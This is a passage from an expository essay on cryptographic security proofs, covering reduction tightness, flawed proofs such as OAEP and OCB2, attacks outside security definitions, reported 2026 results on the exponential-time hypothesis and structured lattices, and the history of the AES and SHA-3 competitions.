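The guess in the first step is right only once in *q* attempts, so solving the RSA problem this way takes about *q* times as much work as forging a signature. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if this factor is small. NIST assigns 112 bits of security to a 2048-bit modulus. If solving the RSA problem for such a modulus takes 2^112 operations and a forger computes 2^60 hashes, the proof guarantees only that forgery takes at least 2^112 / 2^60 = 2^52 operations.

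That guarantee adds nothing, because the forger has already performed 2^60 operations on hashing. The bound is stronger against a forger that computes fewer hashes, and it equals the hashing work at 2^56 operations. The proof therefore guarantees 56 bits of security against any forger, half the strength of the RSA problem. By the number field sieve formula, the owner would need a modulus of about 5,500 bits to get 112 bits of security against a forger that computes 2^60 hashes.

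Coron (2000), in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, found a tighter proof for the same scheme. The reduction flips a biased coin for each hash request instead of betting on a single message. Depending on the coin, it answers with either *r*^*e*, which it can sign, or *y* · *r*^*e*, which it can't. A forgery on a message of the second type gives the root of *y* multiplied by *r*, and dividing by *r* gives the root itself. The reduction succeeds only if every requested signature is on a message of the first type and the forgery is on one of the second. If the forger asks for *s* signatures, this happens about once in 2.7*s* attempts with the best coin bias.

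The loss now depends on the number of signatures instead of the number of hashes. An attacker can compute hashes indefinitely on their own hardware, but must get each signature from the victim. With 2^30 signatures, about a billion, the loss is 2^31.4 and the guarantee is about 81 bits.

Coron later published a proof that no reduction could avoid a loss of about *s*. Ten years after that, Kakvi and Kiltz (2012), in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, found a subtle flaw in it. Coron's proof applies only if anyone can check that a public key defines a reversible operation, which is not the case for the usual RSA keys. They then gave a tight reduction from a different assumption, that nobody can tell whether a small prime *e* divides (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), where *p* and *q* are the secret factors of *N*.

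| Proof | Loss | Guarantee with a 2048-bit modulus | Modulus needed for 112 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Rogaway, 1996 | 2^60 | 52 bits | about 5,500 bits |
| Coron, 2000 | 2^31.4 | 81 bits | about 3,600 bits |
| Kakvi and Kiltz, 2012 | almost none | 112 bits, from another assumption | 2,048 bits |

The scheme stayed the same throughout, and nobody found a better attack on it. The 52-bit figure measured what the first proof guaranteed, not how strong the signatures were. But a loose proof isn't always harmless, and users can't tell in advance whether theirs is.

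### The argument over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), two mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, argue in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that theorems and proofs have limited relevance to cryptography and often lead to confusing and misleading papers. They object to the phrase "provable security" because a reduction proves only a conditional statement, which outsiders can easily mistake for a guarantee.

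In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Oded Goldreich (2006), one of the founders of the theoretical side of the field, calls these claims "utterly wrong" and accuses Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors. He opens the essay with a saying of the engineer Isidor Goldreich that one can build a cabin without foundations, but not a lasting building. The argument became public in 2007, when Koblitz repeated the criticism in a magazine for mathematicians. Trevisan (2007) defended the field in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* and collected the letters of protest.

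Goldreich had already helped to show that the random oracle model can mislead. In 1998 he, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi constructed a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. The signing algorithm checks whether the message is a program that computes the hash function in use, and if so reveals the private key. Such a program exists for every real hash function but not for a true random oracle.

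Koblitz and Menezes found this reassuring because the counterexample was so artificial. Goldreich concluded that a random-oracle proof is only a sanity check, and that designers should drop a scheme that fails it but not treat passing as evidence of security. Bellare and Rogaway, who had introduced the model to practical cryptography in 1993, saw it as a compromise that gives efficient schemes with much of the benefit of a proof. To break a scheme with such a proof, an attacker would have to exploit something specific about the hash function, and for a long time nobody did so against a scheme that people might use. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov came much closer, with an attack on a popular type of system for proving that a computer did a calculation correctly. The attacker can prove a false result whatever hash function is used, but has to choose the calculation.

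Bellare and Rogaway had raised the problem of tightness themselves in their 1996 paper, where they pointed out the loss in their own proof. They wanted designers to calculate the loss and choose key sizes to match. They also proposed a second scheme, PSS, which adds a random value to each message before hashing and has a tight reduction. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that such changes make a scheme stronger. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had obtained a tight proof by adding a single bit to each message, and it is hard to believe that one bit makes forgery a billion times harder.

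A loose proof can also hide a real weakness in a lattice-based scheme. Daniel J. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes one in FrodoKEM, which has a reputation for caution. In the version he attacked, a 128-bit secret determined each ciphertext, and the proof allowed security to fall as the number of ciphertexts rose. An attacker who collects 2^40 ciphertexts sent to one key can encrypt guesses at the secret, compare each result with all of them, and should find a match after about 2^88 guesses. Bernstein considers an attack of that size feasible today, though too large for an academic demonstration. FrodoKEM's designers renamed that version and replaced it.

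### Proofs with mistakes in them

OAEP is a method by Bellare and Rogaway for scrambling a message with a random value before RSA encryption. They published it in 1994 with a proof that it works with any one-way function of the RSA type, and standards bodies adopted it. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can see a target ciphertext and then have other ciphertexts decrypted, although readers had thought it did. He described a function with which the attacker can turn the target into an encryption of a related message, have that decrypted and work back to the original. No reduction of the usual kind can therefore work for every one-way function of the RSA type.

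RSA has an extra algebraic property that blocks the attack. Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern used this property to prove RSA-OAEP secure in the same year, but with a much looser reduction. Koblitz and Menezes asked why nobody had noticed the gap for so long in such a prominent paper. But Shoup found the gap by checking the argument, before anyone had broken the standard.

OCB2 is a mode of operation, a method for applying a block cipher to a long message, and it adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. Despite the proof, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a forgery attack in 2018 that needs one encrypted message and almost no computation.

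OCB2 derives a secret value *L* for each message and masks each position with a different multiple of it: 2*L*, 4*L* and so on, in a number system where addition is XOR. Write E for the block cipher under the secret key. An ordinary first block *M* becomes 2*L* ⊕ E(2*L* ⊕ *M*). The sender treats the final block differently, computing a pad from its mask and its length and XORing the pad with the message. The forgery exploits the difference:

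1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is *ℓ*, the number 128 written as a block. This is the length of a full block in bits. The first ciphertext block is *C* = 2*L* ⊕ E(2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*). XORing the second block's plaintext with its ciphertext gives its pad, E(4*L* ⊕ *ℓ*).
2. The attacker sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext, *C* ⊕ *ℓ*. The receiver treats it as a final block and computes the pad E(2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*), which equals *C* ⊕ 2*L*. Removing the pad leaves the message 2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*.
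3. The correct tag for a one-block message is the encryption of that message XORed with 6*L*. Since 6*L* ⊕ 2*L* = 4*L*, the tag is E(4*L* ⊕ *ℓ*), the pad that the attacker already has.

Rogaway's proof assumed that nobody could see the cipher used in both ways with the same mask, but OCB2 uses 2*L* for an ordinary first block and for the final block of a one-block message. Experts had trusted the proof for 14 years, although its error can be explained in three steps. Other researchers soon extended the forgery to decrypt messages. The attack works however strong the block cipher is, but it doesn't affect the earlier and later versions of OCB, which use masks differently.

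In a paper first circulated in 2004, Bellare and Rogaway wrote that many cryptographic proofs had become essentially unverifiable and that the field might be nearing "a crisis of rigor". They suggested writing each proof as a series of short programs, each slightly different from the last, so that a reader, or eventually a computer, could check each change.

AI models now make such errors easier to find. Aumasson asked several to look for bugs in the proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading conference, and they found problems in most of them. He adds that an incorrect proof doesn't make the result false. Sometimes, though, the scheme itself is insecure. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to attack published constructions, and eight failed at their designers' own stated parameters or claims. In one commitment scheme, which should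 bind a user to a hidden message, the user can open the commitment to any message. In a voting protocol, a coerced voter can no longer hide how they voted. All eight failures were in how the designers built on a hard problem, so the agents did not have to solve the problem itself.

### Attacks outside the definition

A correct security proof covers only the attacks that its definition of security includes. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) found surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right, and argued that even elegant ones miss many types of attack.

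The standard definition for signatures requires that nobody can forge a signature under the victim's key. It does not rule out an attacker creating a new key under which the victim's existing signature is also valid. This is easy with RSA, because the attacker can choose a modulus for which discrete logarithms are easy to compute and then solve for the exponent. In 2015 Andrew Ayer noticed that this broke a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. Owners proved control of a domain by publishing a signature in its records. An attacker could create a key under which the owner's published signature was a valid answer to the attacker's own challenge, and so obtain a certificate for the site.

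Bellare had a similar experience with SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. In 2002 he, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved that its encryption, with small amendments, was secure. Their model assumed that the receiver decrypts a whole packet at once. Real servers decrypt the first block to learn the packet's length, then wait for that many bytes. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent a server a captured block as the start of a new packet and counted the bytes it accepted before reporting an error. Each attempt had a 2^-18 chance of revealing 32 bits of the original message through this count. Paterson and Watson then wrote a model that included this behaviour and proved another version of SSH secure in it.

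Rogaway accepts that definitions are partly products of their time. In a 2009 essay, he described the field's body of work as dependent on its history and sociology, not an inevitable result of its subject. On this view, an attack that a definition misses is a reason to improve the definition. But the improvement comes after the attack, and the usual definitions still leave out some attacks. For example, according to the cr.yp.to blog, the reference software for the new encryption standard ML-KEM needed three rounds of emergency patches against attacks that measure how long the software takes to run.

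A proof of one security property doesn't establish another. VSH, a hash function built from RSA-like operations, has a proof that collisions are hard to find, but as Aumasson points out, it does not resist preimage attacks.

### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

A correct reduction can also become worthless if its assumption is false. This happened to a large body of theory in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day, 26 October. For decades researchers had proved results of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then this problem takes exponential time". Those theorems are still true, but they are no longer a reason to think the problem is hard.

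Neither algorithm has any practical use so far. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input a computer could hold. According to Voss, Anthropic's is faster than exhaustive search only above 10^10000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe.

### The November 2026 lattice results

Post-quantum cryptography, meant to resist quantum computers, depends heavily on the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The attacker sees many linear equations in a list of secret numbers, all modulo some *q*, but each equation is slightly wrong. Schoolbook elimination would find the secret if the equations were exact, but each step combines the errors until they hide the answer. The best attacks treat the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and search for the grid point nearest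 to a given position.

In plain LWE, the coefficients of the equations are all independent. Structured versions arrange them in blocks, and the first row of a block determines the rest. Each block behaves like a polynomial with *n* coefficients, and the secret consists of *k* such polynomials. The number *n* is the degree and *k* is the rank. This structure makes public keys smaller. They take 800 bytes in the smallest version of ML-KEM and 9,616 in the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE. NIST chose structured lattices for both ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and the signature standard ML-DSA.

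On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as about

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is some fixed polynomial in the rank. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them two weeks earlier. For any fixed rank, the running time is quasi-polynomial in the degree, so it grows far more slowly than that of any attack known before.

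The formula alone isn't enough to determine whether ML-KEM is in danger. ML-KEM has a degree of 256, and the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8. If the exponent were exactly 8, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 operations, which a wealthy attacker could carry out once large quantum computers exist. If the hidden polynomial and constants made the exponent about 16 times larger, at 125, the attack would take 2^1000 operations.

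CIRG therefore estimated the cost directly, using AI models to optimise the attack, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM generates each key from a random 256-bit seed, so an attacker could try every seed in 2^256 operations. At the sizes used in practice, the new algorithm needs far more operations than this generic attack.

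The standards also reach higher security levels by increasing *k* while keeping *n* at 256, but the algorithm gains its advantage as *n* grows and slows down sharply as *k* does. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, lists a third NIST signature scheme, FN-DSA, whose analysis may need revising. FN-DSA reaches its higher security level by doubling the degree from 512 to 1024, so an improved version of the attack might matter more for that scheme.

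Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He said the constants made the attack impractical, but that constants often improve. In 2022 he had asked why anyone would "dance on the ledge" by choosing structured lattices to get smaller keys. After reading the paper, he added that the computation required is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

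CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reach practical systems. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also recommends the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine schemes with different foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. Ryan advises existing users to do nothing for now, since a rushed change is riskier than the attack. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run but still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

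Anthropic found no better attack on plain LWE and no better attack of either kind on mainstream schemes with ordinary computers. Its other papers strengthen the theory behind plain LWE, and CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

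### Asymptotic and concrete security

The refuted hypothesis and the lattice algorithm both concern asymptotic security, or how the work of an attack grows with the size of the problem. Neither result has changed the concrete security that users depend on, which is the number of operations an attack needs at the size they use. The same distinction applies to asymptotic evidence in favour of a scheme, but cryptographers have applied it less consistently there.

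Regev proved that anyone who can solve random LWE problems could, with a quantum computer, also solve the hardest cases of certain long-studied lattice problems. Supporters of lattice schemes often cite theorems like this as a guarantee that RSA never had. But the theorem requires large dimensions. The cr.yp.to blog reports that in 2021 Chris Peikert, a leading lattice cryptographer, highlighted a claim that dimension 1460 was enough, and that in 2023 Joel Gärtner traced that claim to a confusion between two lattice problems. Gärtner worked out a complete proof and reduced the required dimension as far as possible, but it was still well above 10,000. The largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1024, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

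The argument had a further problem for structured lattices of rank 1. A 2012 proof reduced the hardness of ring-LWE to that of problems on ideal lattices, but later attacks damaged confidence in those problems, including a quantum polynomial-time attack on the best-known encryption scheme built on them. ML-KEM's designers chose a higher rank partly in response. In June 2026 Bernstein asked on the cr.yp.to blog whether attacks would stay limited to rank 1. Five months later Anthropic's algorithm reached higher ranks, though so far only asymptotically.

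ML-KEM's security levels, like RSA's, are based on how much computation the best known attacks require. That amount has been falling for lattices too. A 2010 proposal estimated that breaking lattices of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations, and many small improvements since then have brought the real figure far below that.

### What a proof does secure

Bellare and Rogaway addressed the asymptotic problem by putting numbers into the theorems. Counter mode, which turns a block cipher into a stream cipher by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a proof of this kind. If an attacker sees *q* blocks encrypted with AES, their chance of telling the output from random data is at most *q*²/2^129, plus whatever advantage they have against AES itself. For 2^32 blocks, or 64 gibibytes, the first term is 2^-65.

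For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the corresponding term is *q*²/2^65, which reaches one half after 2^32 blocks, or 32 gibibytes. The older mode CBC has a similar limit, from which designers could already estimate when to change the key. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent exploited this limit to recover a login cookie from a web connection that used the old 64-bit cipher Triple DES, after capturing about 785 gigabytes.

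Analysts don't have to study AES in counter mode as a separate cipher, because the proof reduces the mode's security to that of AES. The same applies to SHA-3, whose designers proved a similar result about how it uses its internal function. Aumasson cites the security of these high-level structures as one reason he expects symmetric cryptography to survive AI. If the proof is correct and its definition of security fits how people use the mode, an attacker has to break the primitive, so cryptanalysts can focus on the primitive.

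## The AES competition, 1997 to 2001

In 1997 NIST needed a replacement for DES, whose 56-bit key had become too short and whose partly secret design had caused lasting distrust. It invited cryptographers worldwide to submit block ciphers and to attack each other's. Rijndael, designed by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won and became AES.

### The procedure

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January to April 1997 | NIST announces the project, asks for comments on draft criteria and discusses them at a public workshop |
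| September 1997 | Formal call for ciphers |
| August 1998 | First conference. NIST accepts 15 of 21 submissions |
| March 1999 | Second conference, in Rome |
| August 1999 | NIST names five finalists |
| April 2000 | Third conference, in New York |
| October 2000 | NIST selects Rijndael |
| February 2001 | Draft standard, followed by 90 days for comments |
| November 2001 | NIST publishes the standard, FIPS 197 |

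NIST called for a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, published in full and free of royalties worldwide. It ranked security first, then what it called "cost", which included speed and memory, and then qualities such as flexibility and simplicity. Designers had to disclose any patents that might cover their cipher and agree in writing to free use if it won. NIST also warned that it might bring antitrust action against anyone who concealed a patent and later tried to enforce it.

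Nearly 200 people attended the Rome conference, according to Dworkin (1999). NIST put the submitted papers and public comments online, and after each round it published a long report on the reasons for its decisions.

Designers could make small changes after the first round, but only if most of the existing analysis still applied. NIST rejected a new version of CRYPTON because it changed both the S-boxes and how the round keys were prepared. It accepted a change to IBM's cipher MARS that reduced the memory needed. Designers who proposed a security fix were admitting a flaw in the original, which NIST counted against the cipher because it might indicate others.

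### From fifteen ciphers to five

Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round*, list major attacks on five of the candidates:

| Candidate | What analysts found |
|---|---|
| MAGENTA | An attack with 2^64 chosen plaintexts, and another with 2^33 known plaintexts and 2^97 steps |
| LOKI97 | Attacks with about 2^56 known or chosen plaintexts |
| FROG | About one key in a billion is weak, and an attacker can recover it with about 2^56 work |
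| DEAL | The version with a 192-bit key is no stronger than the one with a 128-bit key |
| HPC | One 128-bit key in 256 has 2^30 equivalents that encrypt identically |

All these results appeared within eight months of the first conference. Six cryptographers found the attack on MAGENTA at the conference itself, soon after Deutsche Telekom's team presented the cipher. Four of the six had designed rival candidates. Rijmen and Lars Knudsen, who were also competitors, attacked LOKI97, and three of the designers of Twofish attacked FROG. The competition gave some of the best analysts a reason to study ciphers they might otherwise have ignored.

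Few of these attacks were a practical threat. The one on LOKI97 needs about an exbibyte of text encrypted under a single key. Someone already using MAGENTA might reasonably have ignored an attack that takes 2^97 steps. But NIST had ten other candidates without major flaws, and nobody had yet installed any of them, so eliminating a cipher at this stage had almost no downside. Because the five were also among the slowest candidates, NIST did not have to weigh a flaw against a large advantage in speed.

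NIST eliminated five more ciphers by comparing them with similar candidates. CAST-256 and SAFER+ were slow, conservative designs, and Serpent offered a better combination of security and performance. CRYPTON and E2 resembled Rijndael and Twofish but had smaller security margins and were slower on most machines. DFC was fast only on 64-bit processors. Its designers offered a proof that it resisted certain attacks, but other analysts attacked shortened versions with methods the proof didn't cover. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

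### Margins that depended on who counted

The five finalists were MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In 1999 NIST published their security margins, calculated by two methods. Both expressed the number of rounds a cipher had beyond a minimum as a percentage of that minimum, not of its total rounds. The first method used Eli Biham's minimums. He had estimated, partly by educated guess, how many rounds each cipher needed to resist known attacks, and then added two. The second method was meant to use only the largest number of rounds that anyone had attacked.

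| Finalist | Rounds | Margin by Biham's estimate | Margin over attacked rounds | NIST's final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 32 | 60% | 166% | High |
| RC6 | 20 | −5% | 25% | Adequate |
| Rijndael (128-bit key) | 10 | 25% | 66% | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 88% | 113% | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 14% | 166% | High |

Twofish tied for first place by one method and came fourth by the other. Serpent came first by the estimate of Biham, who was one of its designers. The second method counted 15 attacked rounds for Serpent in 1999, but Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, found attacks on only 9. Known attacks don't disappear, so the 1999 figure must also have included an estimate.

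The 2001 report explains why NIST refused to rank the finalists by margin. One round of Rijndael or Serpent changes the whole block, while the other three finalists need at least two. The number of rounds in MARS was also unclear, because its 16 rounds that use the key sit between 16 simpler ones that don't. Analysts had broken 11 of the keyed rounds without the simpler rounds, but only 5 with them. The margin was therefore 5 of the 16 keyed rounds if the simpler rounds were left out, and 11 if they were included.

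The measure was also biased against ciphers that attracted more study. Rijndael had a simple structure, and analysts could extend the published attack on its predecessor, Square. An unfamiliar design could have a large margin only because nobody had worked out how to attack it. The only attacks NIST knew of that removed rounds from Twofish without changing anything else came from its own designers.

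Statistical tests did not help in judging the ciphers' strength either. Rijndael's output looked random after three rounds, although its designers had already published an attack on six rounds. NIST concluded that the security level of any unbroken cipher was "largely guesswork" and judged all five finalists adequate.

Some members of the public wanted NIST to add rounds, and one proposal was for twice as many as the best attack reached. NIST declined because the commenters disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers. A change would also have required new performance measurements, and the designers hadn't asked for one. Even with 14 rounds, Rijndael would still have been faster than Serpent. In one set of measurements from 1999, Rijndael took 374 processor cycles to encrypt a block on a Pentium, and Serpent took 952. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, so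 a 14-round Rijndael would have taken about 524 cycles.

### What Serpent's extra rounds cost

Serpent's designers believed 16 rounds were enough but used 32, which made it the slowest finalist in software on most platforms. With 16 rounds it would have taken about 476 cycles, not much more than Rijndael.

In hardware, Serpent was often faster than Rijndael. In one simulated chip design that processed many blocks at once, Serpent encrypted 8,030 megabits a second and Rijndael 5,163. This design works only when each block can be encrypted without waiting for the one before. When the chip computed one round at a time, Rijndael was more than twice as fast, at 443 megabits a second compared with Serpent's 202. Serpent also shared almost no circuitry between encryption and decryption, and one study found that supporting both doubled the chip area. The increase was 60 per cent for Rijndael and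 about 10 per cent for the other three finalists.

Serpent performed less well on smart cards. A thief who measures a card's power use can learn about its key, and designers can prevent this by mixing random values into the calculation. With that protection, Serpent took 49,495 cycles per block, compared with 13,867 for Rijndael. Serpent's program also needed four times as much permanent memory as Rijndael's.

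NIST had said that security came first, but it treated all five finalists as secure enough and chose between them mainly on performance. It considered but rejected numerical scoring, because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria and any total would have been open to dispute. It also decided against a backup cipher, because customers would have demanded that products include both. In its final report, NIST wrote that "none of the finalists is outstandingly superior to the rest" and that Rijndael was the best overall.

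People at the third conference had reached a similar view. On a feedback form, they voted for or against each finalist:

| Finalist | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 86 | 10 |
| Serpent | 59 | 7 |
| Twofish | 31 | 21 |
| RC6 | 23 | 37 |
| MARS | 13 | 84 |

The vote didn't bind NIST, but it made the decision easier to accept. Measured security margins did little to decide the vote. The voters preferred Rijndael, whose margin NIST considered only adequate, and rejected MARS by a wide majority, although NIST considered its margin high.

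### Rijndael's algebra

Several commenters worried that Rijndael's algebraic structure was too simple. Its S-box has a formula with only nine terms, while a random table of the same size would need far more. One commenter calculated that if five rounds could be written with a million terms, an attacker with two million pairs of plaintext and ciphertext could break the cipher by solving linear equations. Nobody had shown that such a short expression existed, and NIST gave these concerns little weight.

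In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk announced an attack called XSL, based on the same weakness. The S-box inverts each byte, so a nonzero byte *x* and its inverse *y* satisfy *x* · *y* = 1. Written out in bits, this gives equations with products of at most two unknowns. AES-128 can be expressed as about 8,000 such equations in 1,600 unknown bits, and solving them reveals the key.

Equations of this kind are hard to solve in general. Treating every product of unknowns as a new unknown makes them linear, and they are then easy to solve if there are enough of them. There aren't enough for AES, so XSL multiplies the equations by chosen terms to produce more. Courtois and Pieprzyk estimated that the number of equations would eventually exceed the number of products. They thought this might break AES-256 and the versions of Serpent with longer keys. They also expected the work to grow much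 more slowly with each round than in a differential attack, so Serpent's extra rounds might not have protected it.

The estimate assumed that the new equations contained new information. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, objected that many of them followed from the others. In 2005 Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent showed that XSL as described does not solve the AES equations. The commenters were partly right, however, since the Möbius bridge of 2026 exploits the same inversion step.

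When NIST chose Rijndael, Schneier, one of Twofish's designers, made a forecast that Aumasson quotes. He expected an academic attack within five years, but he didn't expect anyone ever to find an attack that would let people read encrypted traffic. Academic attacks on the full cipher appeared after nine years with related keys and after eleven without them, and no known attack lets anyone read encrypted traffic.

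### Cache timing

The most serious practical problem came from an assumption NIST made in its report, "Table lookup: not vulnerable to timing attacks". One of NIST's stated reasons for choosing Rijndael was that its operations were among the easiest to protect. The same line appears in the 1999 report in a section on smart cards, where it is reasonable because a simple chip takes the same time to read any table entry. But ordinary processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a lookup takes less time if the entry is already there.

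Fast AES software of the time used tables of 256 four-byte entries. In the first round, the program looks up the entry whose number is a plaintext byte XORed with a key byte. The processor loads memory into the cache in lines, typically of 64 bytes, or 16 entries. An attacker who finds out which line the program used learns the top four bits of the entry's number and, if the plaintext is known, the top four bits of the key byte. Doing the same for all 16 key bytes reveals 64 of the 128 key bits, and lookups in the second round reveal the rest.

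In 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a test server by analysing how long its encryptions took. The server reported its own timings, which made the attack easier than usual. Later that year Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer ran a program on the same computer as a Linux disk-encryption system and watched which parts of the cache the encryption disturbed. They recovered the key from 65 milliseconds of measurements, whereas the best attack on the mathematics of the full cipher would take trillions of years.

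NIST could have anticipated this. Paul Kocher had mentioned the risk from caches in 1996, and four of Twofish's designers discussed it in a 1998 paper. But the competition did not test software on a shared computer, and entrants had little reason to propose such a test, since most of their ciphers used tables too. Serpent would have done better, because its fastest software version replaces the tables with logical operations. AES software can do this as well, though it makes encryption somewhat slower on older machines. Most computers now avoid the problem with built-in AES instructions. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) finds these instructions in virtually all modern 64-bit processors.

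### NIST's later reviews

When it chose Rijndael, NIST promised a formal re-evaluation every five years. Yet Mouha, writing for NIST in 2021, said the agency had not yet tried to bring together two decades of research on AES. Mouha counts the biclique and related-key attacks as genuine weaknesses because they don't apply to every cipher of the same size. But a biclique attack does not necessarily lower the official security level, Mouha adds, because NIST defines that level by a number of operations without specifying that each must be a full encryption.

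Mouha's list of attacks also shows how the margins have changed, excluding the biclique attacks, which cover every round of all three versions. The best remaining attack on AES-128 still reaches 7 rounds, as in 2000. With a single unknown key, attacks now reach 9 of the 12 rounds of AES-192, up from 7, and 10 of the 14 rounds of AES-256, up from 8. AES-192 and AES-256 have each lost two rounds of margin, although none of these attacks is remotely practical.

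In 2023 NIST reissued FIPS 197 with clearer wording and no technical changes. In 2024 it proposed standardizing the version of Rijndael with 256-bit blocks. Larger blocks would let common modes safely encrypt more data under one key, and the current limit has become a concern for large systems. Daemen and Rijmen had included the larger block size in their original submission, but NIST left it out of FIPS 197 because it needed further study.

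### How much one success proves

Mouha cites an estimate that the development of AES had an economic impact of more than $250 billion over 20 years. That shows how widely people adopted the cipher, but it is weak evidence for the method used to choose it. AES is only one case, and many of the world's best cipher designers took part in the competition. They might have produced a good standard under almost any reasonable procedure.

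The final choice is especially hard to credit to the competition's method. Nobody has come close to a practical attack on any of the other four finalists, so NIST could have chosen among the five at random and still have a secure standard today. Serpent's larger security margin has not yet been needed. The comparison isn't quite fair to Rijndael, because analysts have studied it far more since it became the standard. For the same reason, its survival is better evidence of its own strength than of the competition's merit.

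The first round is better evidence, because outsiders found major flaws in five of the 15 ciphers within eight months, although each team had thought its cipher good enough to protect government data for decades. An agency that had commissioned a single design might have received one of those five. The cache attacks are evidence in the other direction, because the final report still contained a false statement about timing after three years of public scrutiny. The competition was good at finding the kinds of flaw that its entrants had a reason to look for.

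## The SHA-3 competition, 2007 to 2012

The collision attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 in 2004 and 2005 left SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as NIST's only hash standard without a serious known attack. SHA-2 uses the same kinds of operation as the two older designs and chains message blocks together in much the same way, so cryptographers feared that it would be broken next. NIST wanted a successor ready in case that happened. After two workshops, it opened its next large competition with a call for designs in November 2007.

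NIST first planned to ask for a function as close as possible to a random oracle. *Status Report on the First Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Regenscheid, Perlner and colleagues, 2009) says that cryptographers strongly criticised this as too subjective. NIST replaced it with specific targets. For an *n*-bit fingerprint, finding a collision should take 2^(*n*/2) operations and finding a preimage 2^*n*. The preimage target led to a dispute after the competition, though it had seemed uncontroversial when NIST set it.

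### From 64 submissions to five finalists

NIST received 64 submissions by October 2008 and accepted 51 in December. It rejected the other 13 because they were incomplete or did not meet the formal requirements, without considering their security. It chose 14 candidates for the second round in July 2009 and five finalists in December 2010, and announced Keccak as the winner on 2 October 2012.

Analysts had about seven months to study 51 hash functions in the first round, compared with a year for 15 ciphers in the first round of the AES competition. They still broke many of the designs quickly. During the round, *The SHA-3 Zoo*, a website that collected attacks on the candidates, listed 10 that their designers had withdrawn or conceded were broken. It also listed serious attacks on some of the remaining candidates, such as a preimage attack on Blender.

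NIST kept some candidates despite attacks against them. It told designers that an attack requiring far more computing resources than a generic collision search might not disqualify a function, if the attack seemed unlikely to improve and the design had other merits. But it also took account of attacks that had been early warnings, such as the collision from a chosen starting value that preceded the break of MD5.

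NIST eliminated other candidates for being too slow, keeping only designs that could run about as fast as SHA-2 without losing their security. It also favoured a variety of designs, so that one new type of attack would be less likely to rule out most of the remaining candidates.

Survival at this stage was therefore weak evidence of strength. Regenscheid and colleagues admit that many of the 14 had received little or no outside cryptanalysis, and they knew of none for Fugue. CubeHash seemed the best understood, because its simple design and adjustable settings had attracted analysts.

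### MD6 and the demand for a proof

MD6 left the competition although nobody had broken it. Ron Rivest, who had also designed MD5, led its team. MD6 used 104 rounds for a 256-bit fingerprint and came with a proof that it resisted differential attacks. Matching SHA-2's speed would have meant cutting this to 30 to 40 rounds, too few for the proof to work, according to Schneier's *MD6 Withdrawn from SHA-3 Competition*. In July 2009 Rivest told NIST that MD6 was not ready for the next round, although it still appeared to be secure. He also suggested that NIST should require every candidate to have a proof of resistance to differential attacks.

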